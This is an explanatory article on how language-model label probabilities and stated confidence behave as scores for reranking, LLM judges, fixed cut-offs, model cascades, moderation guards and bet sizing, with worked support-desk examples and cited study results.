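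On classification without reasoning, stated confidence did slightly better than label probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.661 compared with 0.623. With reasoning, label probabilities fell to 0.529, close to chance, while stated confidence barely changed, at 0.659. This fits the earlier finding that a chain of reasoning can determine the label before the software reads its probability.

For a ranked queue, the support desk could collect the stated confidence and the token probability for the same closed tickets and compare their AUROC. If the staff can handle only the first ten tickets, those with the same stated confidence need a second score to break ties. Digit weighting can provide one only if the interface returns token probabilities.

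The effect of a fixed cut-off also depends on which numbers the model states. If it states 90% and 95% but nothing in between, cut-offs of 91% and 94% accept the same tickets. Repeating the same few numbers matters more when they determine the size of a bet. A bettor who used the Kelly rule on even-money bets and treated the stated confidence as the probability of winning would stake 90% of their capital whenever the model stated 95%, which Qwen3-32B did for more than half of the reviews.

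## How well do token probabilities rank items?

An exaggerated score does less harm in a ranked list than in a bet, because a list uses only the order of the scores. Researchers have tested ranking by label probabilities mainly on search results and on texts to be graded. It usually works fairly well for both, especially if the program reads the probabilities before the model writes any reasoning.

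### Search results ordered by P(Yes)

Many search systems first fetch perhaps 100 passages with a fast method, such as the keyword formula BM25, then use a slower model, called a reranker, to put them in a better order. In pointwise reranking, the program gives a language model the query and one passage and asks whether the passage is relevant. The allowed answers are "true" and "false" (or "Yes" and "No"), and the score, $R$, is the label probability of "true".

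The program repeats this for every passage and sorts by $R$. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) traces the method to MonoT5, a reranker from 2020. Suppose someone at the support desk searches the help pages for "charged twice":

| Help page | Logit of "true" | Logit of "false" | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for duplicate payments | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.88 |
| How billing dates work | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
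| Changing a payment card | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.38 |

The last page has the highest logit for "true" but ranks last, because its logit for "false" is higher still.

The usual measure of such rankings is NDCG@10. It adds up the relevance of the first ten results, weighting position $i$ by $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. A relevant passage in third place counts half as much as one in first place. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

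Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 386,000 labelled examples from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Reranking BM25's top 100 passages with this model raised NDCG@10 by 20 to 26 points on five test sets, including a rise from 50.6 to 74.6 on the 2019 set, DL19. On BRIGHT, a set of queries that require reasoning, the score rose only from 27.0 to 31.0. Rerankers with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters lowered the BRIGHT score to 24.6 and 19.0. BM25 had an advantage on BRIGHT because its queries included reasoning from GPT-4 that the rerankers did not receive.

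Models can also rank passages without this training, but less well. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.2 on DL19 before training and 73.2 after. Basch and colleagues used untrained models to find the parts of a paper that answer a reviewer's comment. The best model placed 21% of the correct passages in its top ten, compared with 15% for BM25 and 19% for the best embedding model, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts.

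### Reasoning before the label

Jedidi and colleagues trained some rerankers to answer "true" or "false" directly and others to write out their reasoning first. On the MS MARCO test sets, the reasoning rerankers scored 3.7 to 5.3 points lower on average. On DL19, the direct 7B model gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning model gave almost none a score in that range and scored 29% above 0.9. With 100 passages per query, that is about 29 passages, so very small differences in score determine which of them rank in the top ten.

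The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. The same 7B model got worse at separating relevant from irrelevant passages on four of the five test sets, but its average NDCG@10 rose by 1.4 points. A team that chose a reranker by its classification accuracy could therefore pick one that ranks passages less well.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning models' classification accuracy to that of the direct models in most tests, but their NDCG@10 was still 0.3 to 3.7 points lower. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B gave a label both before and after its reasoning. Ranking by the first label scored 72.7 on DL19, compared with 68.2 for the second.

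Chen and colleagues argue that written text cannot carry all the fine distinctions that a ranking needs. Their two-label experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the model has already written the first label when it reaches the second, and copying that label would also push the probability towards 0 or 1.

Finer training labels seemed to help. Chen and colleagues trained direct models to give a grade from 0 to 4 as well as a true-or-false label, and ranked passages by an equal mix of the two scores. This raised the 8B model's score on DL19 from 71.2 to 73.3 and the 14B model's from 69.9 to 73.3. Some of the 14B model's gain may be due to chance, since the original version's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three training runs.

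### Weighting the grades

Many developers use a language model as a judge that grades answers, for example from 1 to 5. The simplest program keeps the most likely grade or draws one at random. Another option is the probability-weighted mean, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, which uses the whole distribution. Suppose a judge grades two draft replies to a customer:

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely grade | Weighted mean |
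|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Reply Y | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |

The replies tie if the program keeps only the most likely grade for each, but Y ranks higher by weighted mean. If the program sampled one grade for each reply, Y would win 55% of the time, X would win 11.5%, and the two would tie 33.5%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the weighted mean with the most likely grade on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results when the judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning:

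| Judge | RewardBench, most likely grade | RewardBench, weighted mean | MT-Bench, most likely grade | MT-Bench, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Most of the weighted mean's gain over the most likely grade comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The weighted mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 points of the 4-point gain. For Llama, breaking ties on 35% of pairs accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most likely grades still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

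Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six small judges on tasks such as summarization and translation, and the weighted mean again usually did better than the most likely grade. They also trained a small network to combine the six judges' grades. The network's average Spearman correlation with human grades (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.310 using only weighted means and 0.263 using only the most likely grades, both of which are low. On one set of translations, the best of three small judges had a correlation of 0.190, compared with 0.433 for COMET, a metric built for judging translations.

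The best grading scale also varied by judge and dataset, with each of five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, coming first for at least one combination. Choosing the scale using separate labelled data gave an average correlation of 0.187, barely above the 0.181 from always using 1–10 but clearly above the 0.149 from always using 1–5.

Changing the temperature before averaging can reorder the mean scores, although any strictly increasing correction applied to the means afterward preserves their order. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.45 for a score of 5 and 0.55 for a 3, and another has 0.80 for a 4 and 0.20 for a 3. Their means are 3.9 and 3.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the means become 3.80 and 3.94, so the second answer ranks higher.

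### One at a time, in pairs or in lists

A program can also ask the model to compare items directly. Scoring 100 passages one at a time takes 100 calls to the model. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 calls, or twice that if the program presents each pair in both orders to offset option-order bias. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes versions that need fewer calls because they use the comparisons inside a sorting algorithm. Listwise methods put many passages into one prompt. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes one design in which each passage has an identifier and the program ranks the passages by the logits of those identifiers at the first token of the reply.

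Whether comparison helps depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi report these accuracies on RewardBench, all based on probabilities:

| Judge | Grades each answer separately | Picks the better of two | Reasons, then picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

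The small judges did best when they graded each item separately. GPT-4o did better comparing pairs, and on MT-Bench it also did well ranking a whole list at once. Its written ranking agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, and a ranking based on token probabilities agreed on 85.9%, so using the probabilities did not improve the list.

Token probabilities can help a great deal when a model judging two answers changes its verdict after the answers swap places, as Llama often did. In a version that allowed ties and used reasoning, counting these contradictory verdicts as ties gave Llama an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy to 73.1%.

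Pairwise verdicts may not form a ranking, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts were inconsistent in this or a similar way in 15.2% of the sets of answers. Combining the probabilities from both orders of presenting the answers cut this to 4.4%. Using probability-weighted mean grades on a finer scale also reduced conflicts between grades and pairwise verdicts from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of that second drop occurs because equal grades count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer, and weighted means are seldom equal.

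### Ranking research by quality

Thelwall and Yang had GPT-4o-mini grade 96,800 articles from Britain's 2021 research assessment, using only each article's title and abstract. They also tested whether the probabilities of its grades rank the articles better than the grades themselves. For the sample reply described earlier, "Score: 3*", the mean of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, was 2.997.

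The assessment's organizers had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang checked the grades against the average score of each article's department. This average is a rough substitute, since good departments also publish weaker papers, but it can still show which method ranks articles better if none of the methods favors particular departments.

Weighted means had the highest correlation with the departmental scores in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. They improved only slightly on the usual method, which has the model write about an article before grading it and averages the scores from several runs. Weighted means were best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields, though some of these fields were tiny (classics had 55 articles).

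Without the weighting, the short prompt did worse than the usual method, so the benefit came from the probabilities, not the new wording. Discussing the article may therefore improve the grade itself, even though reasoning tends to make label probabilities more extreme.

Asking the model to state a percentage for each grade worked much worse. In the life and health sciences, it gave the same four figures in more than half of its replies: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. Across all fields, when the model stated these figures for an article, over 90% of the grades it actually gave were 3s.

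Thelwall and Yang recommend the weighted means for ranking articles, not for estimating the grades that experts would give. The model used a narrower range of grades than the experts did, and its average grade was different.

### What damages the order

Saturation is one cause of a poor ranking. Among the articles in the life and health sciences, the most common results were a grade of 3 or 4 with a probability that rounded to 100%. Articles with the same rounded result tie. Suppose two tickets have log-odds of 8 and 12. Their probabilities, 0.99966 and 0.99999, both round to 1.000 at three decimals. Sorting by log-odds keeps the tickets apart, and the program can calculate the log-odds by subtracting one label's logprob from the other's. Labelled cases can then show whether differences at that extreme are meaningful.

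The ranking also becomes less accurate when the prompt biases the scores of some items more than others. If the evidence contributes 1.0 to the first ticket's log-odds and 0.6 to the second's, and the biases are −0.3 and +0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so the ticket with weaker evidence ranks higher. Differences in length, language or format could cause the biases to vary in this way.

Basch and colleagues' results suggest that mixing types of items may make ranking less accurate. Qwen3 30B placed 21% of the correct items in its top ten when short captions, paragraphs and whole sections were ranked together. The figure was 54% when the list contained only paragraphs and the correct item was one of them, though some of the difference arises because shorter lists are easier to rank. Predicting the correct item's type first and discarding all other types lowered the figure from 21% to 6%,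 because a wrong prediction removed the correct item.

Scores from different questions are even harder to compare. Suppose a model scores the relevant passage 0.55 and the irrelevant one 0.30 for one search query, and 0.95 and 0.80 for another. Each list is in the right order, but if a program merges them, the irrelevant passage at 0.80 ranks above the relevant one at 0.55. NDCG misses this problem because it evaluates each query's list separately. A support desk that asks "Is a refund due?" about some tickets and "Is this urgent?" about others should check that the scores are comparable before sorting all the answers into one queue.

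### Why the top score is too high

Picking the highest score also tends to pick the luckiest error. Suppose 100 tickets each have a true chance of 0.5 of needing a refund, and each score equals 0.5 plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score averages

$$0.5 + 2.51 \times 0.1 \approx 0.75$$

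Any one score has a 99.4% chance of being below 0.75, but the chance that all 100 are below it is only $0.9938^{100}$, or about 54%. The inflation grows with the length of the list:

| Number of tickets | Average top score | True chance for the top ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

If the software passes on 0.75 as the winner's probability, a later step with a cut-off of 0.7 will act on a ticket that is no more likely than the others to need a refund. A bettor who used the same 0.75 in the Kelly rule for an even-money bet would stake half their capital when the right stake is zero.

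A ranking can be useful and still have this problem. Suppose the true chances vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true chance for a ticket with score $s$ is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - m)$$

With $m = 0.5$ and both standard deviations at 0.1, the top score among 100 tickets averages 0.85, but that ticket's true chance averages 0.68. The top-scoring ticket is better on average than a randomly chosen one, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

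Scoring the top-ranked ticket again and using only the new score removes the error that changes between runs, but not a bias that the prompt gives that ticket every time. A record of past top-ranked tickets avoids both problems if they came from lists of similar length and quality. If 60 of the last 100 top-ranked tickets needed a refund, 0.60 is a better probability to pass on than the current ticket's own score.

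## What goes wrong when a pipeline acts at a fixed threshold?

A fixed cut-off lets more tickets through when the scores are too high and fewer when they are too low, whereas a top-ten list stays the same length. Suppose the support desk pays a refund automatically when the label probability of "refund due" is at least 0.9, and sends all other tickets to a larger model or a person. One day, "refund due" is the most probable label on 1,000 tickets. Of these, 400 score 0.98, 200 score 0.92, 250 score 0.80 and 150 score 0.60.

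The table shows what happens in three cases: these scores are accurate, overconfidence doubles their log-odds, or a prompt change lowers their log-odds by 0.375.

| Scores | Refunds paid automatically | Of which not due | Tickets sent on | Of which refund due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 600 | 24 | 400 | 290 |
| Log-odds doubled | 850 | 74 | 150 | 90 |
| Log-odds lowered by 0.375 | 400 | 8 | 600 | 474 |

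Doubling the log-odds raises 0.80 to 0.94, so 250 more tickets pass and the number of wrong payments triples. Lowering the log-odds reduces 0.92 to 0.89, so 200 more tickets go to the next stage. Staff would notice the longer queue the same day. The shorter queue in the second row looks like an improvement unless someone checks the refunds the desk has already paid.

### Putting costs in the prompt

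The cost formula gives a cut-off of 0.9 for a desk that loses nine times as much from a wrong refund as from a missed one. If those costs change, the desk can move the cut-off, or keep it and describe the new costs in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested the second option on the diabetes records.

The models' internal activations in that experiment did contain information about each patient's risk. A simple classifier fitted to them distinguished patients who had diabetes from those who didn't with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional methods do on the same data. A second classifier showed that the activations also reflected which kind of mistake the prompt described as worse.

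The decisions rarely reflected the stated costs properly. Liu and colleagues tested 11 cost ratios, from a miss being 20 times worse than a false alarm to the reverse, in three phrasings. Only the two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, passed, and only with the original wording. Both failed when the researchers paraphrased the sentence about costs. With one paraphrase, Qwen2.5-32B moved towards LOW as misses became more costly.

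Even in the two successful cases, the log-odds moved too little. If a system keeps its cut-off at 0.5 and the log-odds have to reflect how bad each error is, the log-odds of HIGH should rise by ln 10, or 2.30, when misses go from twice as bad as false alarms to 20 times as bad. That figure assumes calibrated log-odds, and exaggerated ones would have to move further. On average, they rose by 0.71 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen. When false alarms went from twice as bad as misses to 20 times as bad, the log-odds fell by 0.24 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen.

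Costs therefore belong in the cut-off. Lowering it can only add HIGH decisions and raising it can only remove them, even if the scores are poor. The experiment tested four old models on one dataset, without reasoning, so newer models may follow stated costs better. A team relying on stated costs would have to test its exact wording and retest it whenever the wording or model changed.

### One cut-off for several languages

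A cut-off can also affect groups of users differently. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial decision interfaces on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The interfaces return a probability for each option on a fixed list, so a developer doesn't have to extract token probabilities. The options were 59 things a user might want, such as setting an alarm. The researchers accepted any answer with a probability of at least 0.9.

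OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right option for a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its probabilities were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, respectively. At the fixed threshold, only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply. The table gives the overall results for English and Swahili per 1,000 requests.

| Interface and language | Handled automatically | Of which wrong | Sent to a person | Of which the model had right |
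|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, English | 590 | 30 | 410 | 220 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Swahili | 360 | 21 | 640 | 320 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, English | 750 | 27 | 250 | 160 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, Swahili | 410 | 21 | 590 | 330 |
| Perplexity Decider, English | 780 | 28 | 220 | 130 |
| Perplexity Decider, Swahili | 480 | 19 | 520 | 240 |

Few of the automatic answers were wrong in either language, so a team that monitored only errors would see few problems. The main disadvantage for Swahili speakers is that many more of their requests go to a person even though the model understood them.

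All 50 other languages had lower coverage (the share of requests handled automatically) than English on all three interfaces. Part of the difference is due to the models being less accurate outside English. But among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version still passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

A model's ECE can be similar across languages even when its coverage differs widely, because a model can be calibrated in two languages and still give lower scores in one of them. For GPT-6 Luna, no language's ECE differed from that of English by more than 1.8 points, but coverage differed by up to 32 points.

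Separate cut-offs for each language do not close the gap either. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's cut-off to a 5% error rate, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. Translating requests into English first worked better, reducing the gap at the 0.9 cut-off to between 0.8 and 1.4 points among requests answered correctly in both languages. But with cut-offs fitted to the 5% error rate, English still led by 7 to 14 points.

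Most of these requests were translated from English, which might have put the other languages at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested 622 requests native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the English translation passed the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original.

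### When the questions are equally hard

On harder tasks, the scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for any cut-off to work. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on MMLU exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. The label probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models got about half as many questions right.

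A score may rank answers badly because the questions are hard, whatever the language. Grimbly tested this in two ways. The first compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions, chosen to match accuracy. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because the English scores also ranked answers to those questions poorly. The second compared questions that were equally hard in English, judging by how often other models got them wrong, and 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method.

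The second comparison is closer to what users experience, since two people asking the same question in different languages would get scores of different quality. But it does not show that language alone weakens the scores, because questions that are equally hard in English were harder for the models in the African languages at almost every level.

Qwen2.5-32B was right 39% of the time in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.48. If its scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.87, so many wrong answers would probably pass a 0.9 cut-off. With the assistant requests, many right answers failed to pass.

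Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions each model could answer if the cut-off were strict enough to keep its error rate no higher than in English. The average was 7.6%, so a person would have to answer about 924 of every 1,000. If the same answers had been ranked perfectly, with every correct one above every wrong one, the models could have handled 50.8%. Even 7.6% is optimistic, because Grimbly chose the cut-offs on the same answers he used to measure the errors.

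Recalibrating the scores separately for each language cut the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share stayed at 7.5% because the correction kept the scores in the same order. Recalibration would still make a fixed cut-off of 0.9 safer by rejecting many wrong answers, but it could not help identify more right answers to accept. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points, but closed only about a quarter of the AUROC gap for questions of equal difficulty in English.

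### Scores from moderation models

Many platforms use a language model to decide whether a post is harmful. Some models, known as guards, are trained for this and answer with a token such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe", divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", serves as a risk score.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general-purpose models and guards on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models chose between A for flagging an item and B for leaving it alone. These are the results for five of them when the more probable label decides:

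| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |

OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed more than half of the harmful items. A team that chose the model with the lowest ECE would have picked the one that caught the fewest harmful items.

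The right choice also depends on how common harmful posts are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are harmful and the error rates in the table hold. Gemma would flag 185 harmful posts and about 2,670 harmless ones, so only 6% of its flags would be right, compared with 77% on Hu's balanced data. OLMo would flag only about 960 harmless posts but would miss 108 harmful ones.

A stricter cut-off of 0.9 would reduce the false alarms, but it is hard to predict from the raw scores by how much. The best calibration temperature for each general-purpose model ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At those temperatures, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.69 for OLMo and 0.56 for Llama, so a pipeline with the same cut-off would remove posts on much weaker evidence if it used Llama.

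Guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average, and were usually better calibrated. On datasets that did not overlap with their training data, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a low "unsafe" score may mean only that a post is outside the policy. Platforms also change how strictly they enforce their rules. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexGuard* that moderation models trained to give a single yes-or-no answer were brittle under such changes, and trained a model to score the severity of the risk instead.

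Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers helps more with some models than others. When Hu removed the least confidently scored half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. Stated confidence was better calibrated than label probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but label probabilities were better for choosing which items to review.

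Developers often default to a threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards at 0.5 as a standard threshold, and also uses a measure that covers all possible thresholds. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, report seeing people use 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.

### Deferring to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Suppose the support desk's small model costs 1 cent per ticket and the large model costs 20 cents. With accurate scores, the small model passes on 400 of the desk's 1,000 tickets, so the desk spends 10 dollars on the small model and 80 on the large one, compared with 200 dollars for using the large model on everything. If the small model becomes overconfident and passes on only 150 tickets, wrong payments triple, but a team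 that tracks only spending would just see the total fall from 90 dollars to 40.

Cascades can save a great deal when the scores are good enough. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites work by Jung and colleagues that cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small model graded student work and sent decisions to a large model when its stated confidence was low. Compared with always using the large model, this reduced costs by 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models. The researchers chose each cut-off on the same data they used to evaluate it, so a live system might do worse. There may also be few cut-offs to choose from, since *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (2025) reports only 16 to 23 distinct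 stated confidence values per model.

Adding a third or fourth model to a cascade rarely helps. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best choice of a single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

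The scores seem to be what limits deeper cascades. When Bouchard simulated scores that had a high AUROC and depended only on whether the current model was right, allowing more than two models improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Real scores may often be low on questions that the next model will also get wrong, and passing those questions on adds cost without fixing the error.

### How a filter changes the next score

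The larger model in a cascade receives a different mix of cases than the small model does. Suppose the larger model would give a score of 0.9 to 1,000 tickets. It is right on 95% of the 800 easy ones but only 70% of the 200 hard ones. It is therefore right on 90% overall, so the score is calibrated across all 1,000.

Now suppose the small model handles 650 of the easy tickets and 50 of the hard ones. The larger model gets 150 of each. With the same parameters and prompt, it still scores them all 0.9 but is right on only 82.5%. If the desk chose the second cut-off using all tickets, it would expect 10% of the answers it accepts from the larger model to be wrong, but 17.5% would be.

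The second model's score stays calibrated after filtering only if, among tickets with the same score, the model is right as often on those that pass the filter as on those that don't. This is unlikely in a cascade, which is designed to pass on the difficult cases. The desk should therefore choose the second cut-off using tickets that the first model sent on, and choose it again if the first cut-off changes.

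The same problem affects methods with formal guarantees. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that no formula turns a target error rate into a confidence cut-off, because the errors depend on the mix of questions, scores and right answers. In its alternative, each model produces a set of plausible answers. Labelled data determine how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and the cascade uses the size of each set to decide whether to pass the question on.

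The guarantee weakens with several models. If the cascade has $K$ models and each set may miss the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the final set contains the right answer with probability at least $1 - K\alpha$, which is 85% for three models and $\alpha = 0.05$. The guarantee returns to 95% if selection by the earlier models does not change how often the later sets contain the right answer. The paper's measurements were consistent with this condition.

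### Multiplying scores along a chain

Before it pays a refund automatically, the desk's software might decide that a refund is due, extract the amount from the message and find the customer's account. If each step has an accurate score of 0.9, multiplying the scores gives a 0.73 chance that the whole payment is right, but this assumes that errors in the three steps are independent.

The exact rule for two steps is

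$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{first right}) \times P(\text{second right} \mid \text{first right})$$

Multiplying the scores assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, three scores of 0.9 show only that the chance of a fully correct payment is between 0.70 and 0.90. It cannot exceed 0.90, the chance that any one step is right. It falls to 0.70 if no two steps ever fail on the same ticket, because their 10% failure rates then add up to 30%.

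When steps fail for the same reasons, the true share of correct payments moves towards the upper limit. If every failure comes from the same 100 garbled messages in 1,000, then 900 payments are correct and the product of the scores is too low. A desk that required a product of 0.9 would need scores of about 0.965 at each step, and would send many correct payments to staff.

Shared causes of error are more dangerous when two models check the same decision. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of tickets. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 tickets in 1,000. But if the second model is wrong on 60% of the tickets the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on about 60 in 1,000. Models that read the same ambiguous message, or learned from similar data, may well make the same mistakes.

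Miscalibration also grows along a chain. If the three scores of 0.9 should each have been 0.8 and the steps are independent, the true chance of a correct payment is 0.51 instead of 0.73. An earlier mistake can even raise a later score. If the first step extracts the wrong order number, the next may find an account that matches it perfectly and return a score of 0.99. It is more reliable to check a sample of completed payments and record how often the entire chain was right.

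### Scores that move under an unchanged cut-off

All these problems can appear in a pipeline that worked when the team first tested it, because the scores can change while the cut-off stays at 0.9. The most obvious cause is a new model. Without any mention of costs in the prompt, the four models in the diabetes study flagged very different shares of patients:

| Model | Patients with diabetes flagged | Patients without diabetes flagged |
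|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |

All four models used the same prompt and labelled a patient HIGH when that label was more probable than LOW. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B would add 210 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy patients and catch 100 more of every 1,000 patients with diabetes.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Every response that Yao and colleagues received from the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces included a dated model version. OpenAI's model, then in public beta, had no version in its name, so a developer could not have told from the name whether the model had changed.

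Small prompt edits can move scores just as much. Liu and colleagues added a sentence saying that misses and false alarms were equally costly. The median log-odds of HIGH fell by 0.25 to 0.375 in three models and by 1.125 in Llama 3.1 70B. A drop of 1.125 lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.75, so only patients who had scored at least 0.965 would still pass the 0.9 cut-off. The sentence may have corrected a tendency to treat misses as worse, but a team that added it for clarity would not expect the pipeline to handle so many cases differently.

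In Hu's moderation tests, rewording the policy switched a model between mainly over-flagging and mainly under-flagging in only 1 of 12 model-dataset combinations. Swapping the letters assigned to the two options did so in 4 of 12, all with Gemma or OLMo.

Quantization is another possible cause. It stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly changes the logits. The effect on a cut-off is hard to estimate from these studies. Grimbly used 4-bit versions of two models, and Hu ran one model at a mixture of precisions, but neither compared a quantized and an unquantized version of the same model on the same items. A team that hasn't made that comparison should treat a quantized model as a new one.

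Rounding is one reason scores vary between runs of the same model on the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are, and so produce slightly different logits for the same prompt.

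When the model answers directly, such differences mostly affect cases close to the threshold. When it reasons first, a tiny difference can change one early word and lead to a different answer, and the model may again give that answer's label a probability close to 1.

The share of cases that pass the cut-off is easy to track without labels, and a sudden change is a useful warning. But the share can stay stable even if the wrong cases have replaced the right ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how to respond to drift. Where a change made the model worse, the useful repair was to recheck the cut-off in every new period. Repeatedly retraining on new data was useful where the change did not make the model worse.

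### Evidence from live systems

Companies now sell products designed for this kind of pipeline. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) gives examples such as software that decides whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice. OpenAI made its decision interface generally available in October 2026, and its *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) includes a section on how teams use the interface.

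The results above come from benchmarks and existing datasets. No public account of a live system appears to give its cut-off together with the share of cases it handled automatically and how many of those it got wrong. Yao and colleagues did not measure how long people waited when the system deferred their requests, or whether the reviewers decided correctly. Both could matter as much as the scores, because a reviewer whose queue grows from 400 tickets to 600 may respond more slowly or check each ticket less carefully.

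## What goes wrong when the score sets the size of a bet?

When the score sets the size of a bet, every exaggeration puts more money at risk, whereas with a fixed cut-off an exaggerated score does harm only if it moves a case across the cut-off. A bettor who stakes too much as a result can lose nearly all of their capital, even on a series of favorable bets.

### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a gambler's money can grow if the gambler receives advance information about the results over an unreliable channel. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of their capital on an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$. A win multiplies the capital by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

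$$g(f) = p \ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

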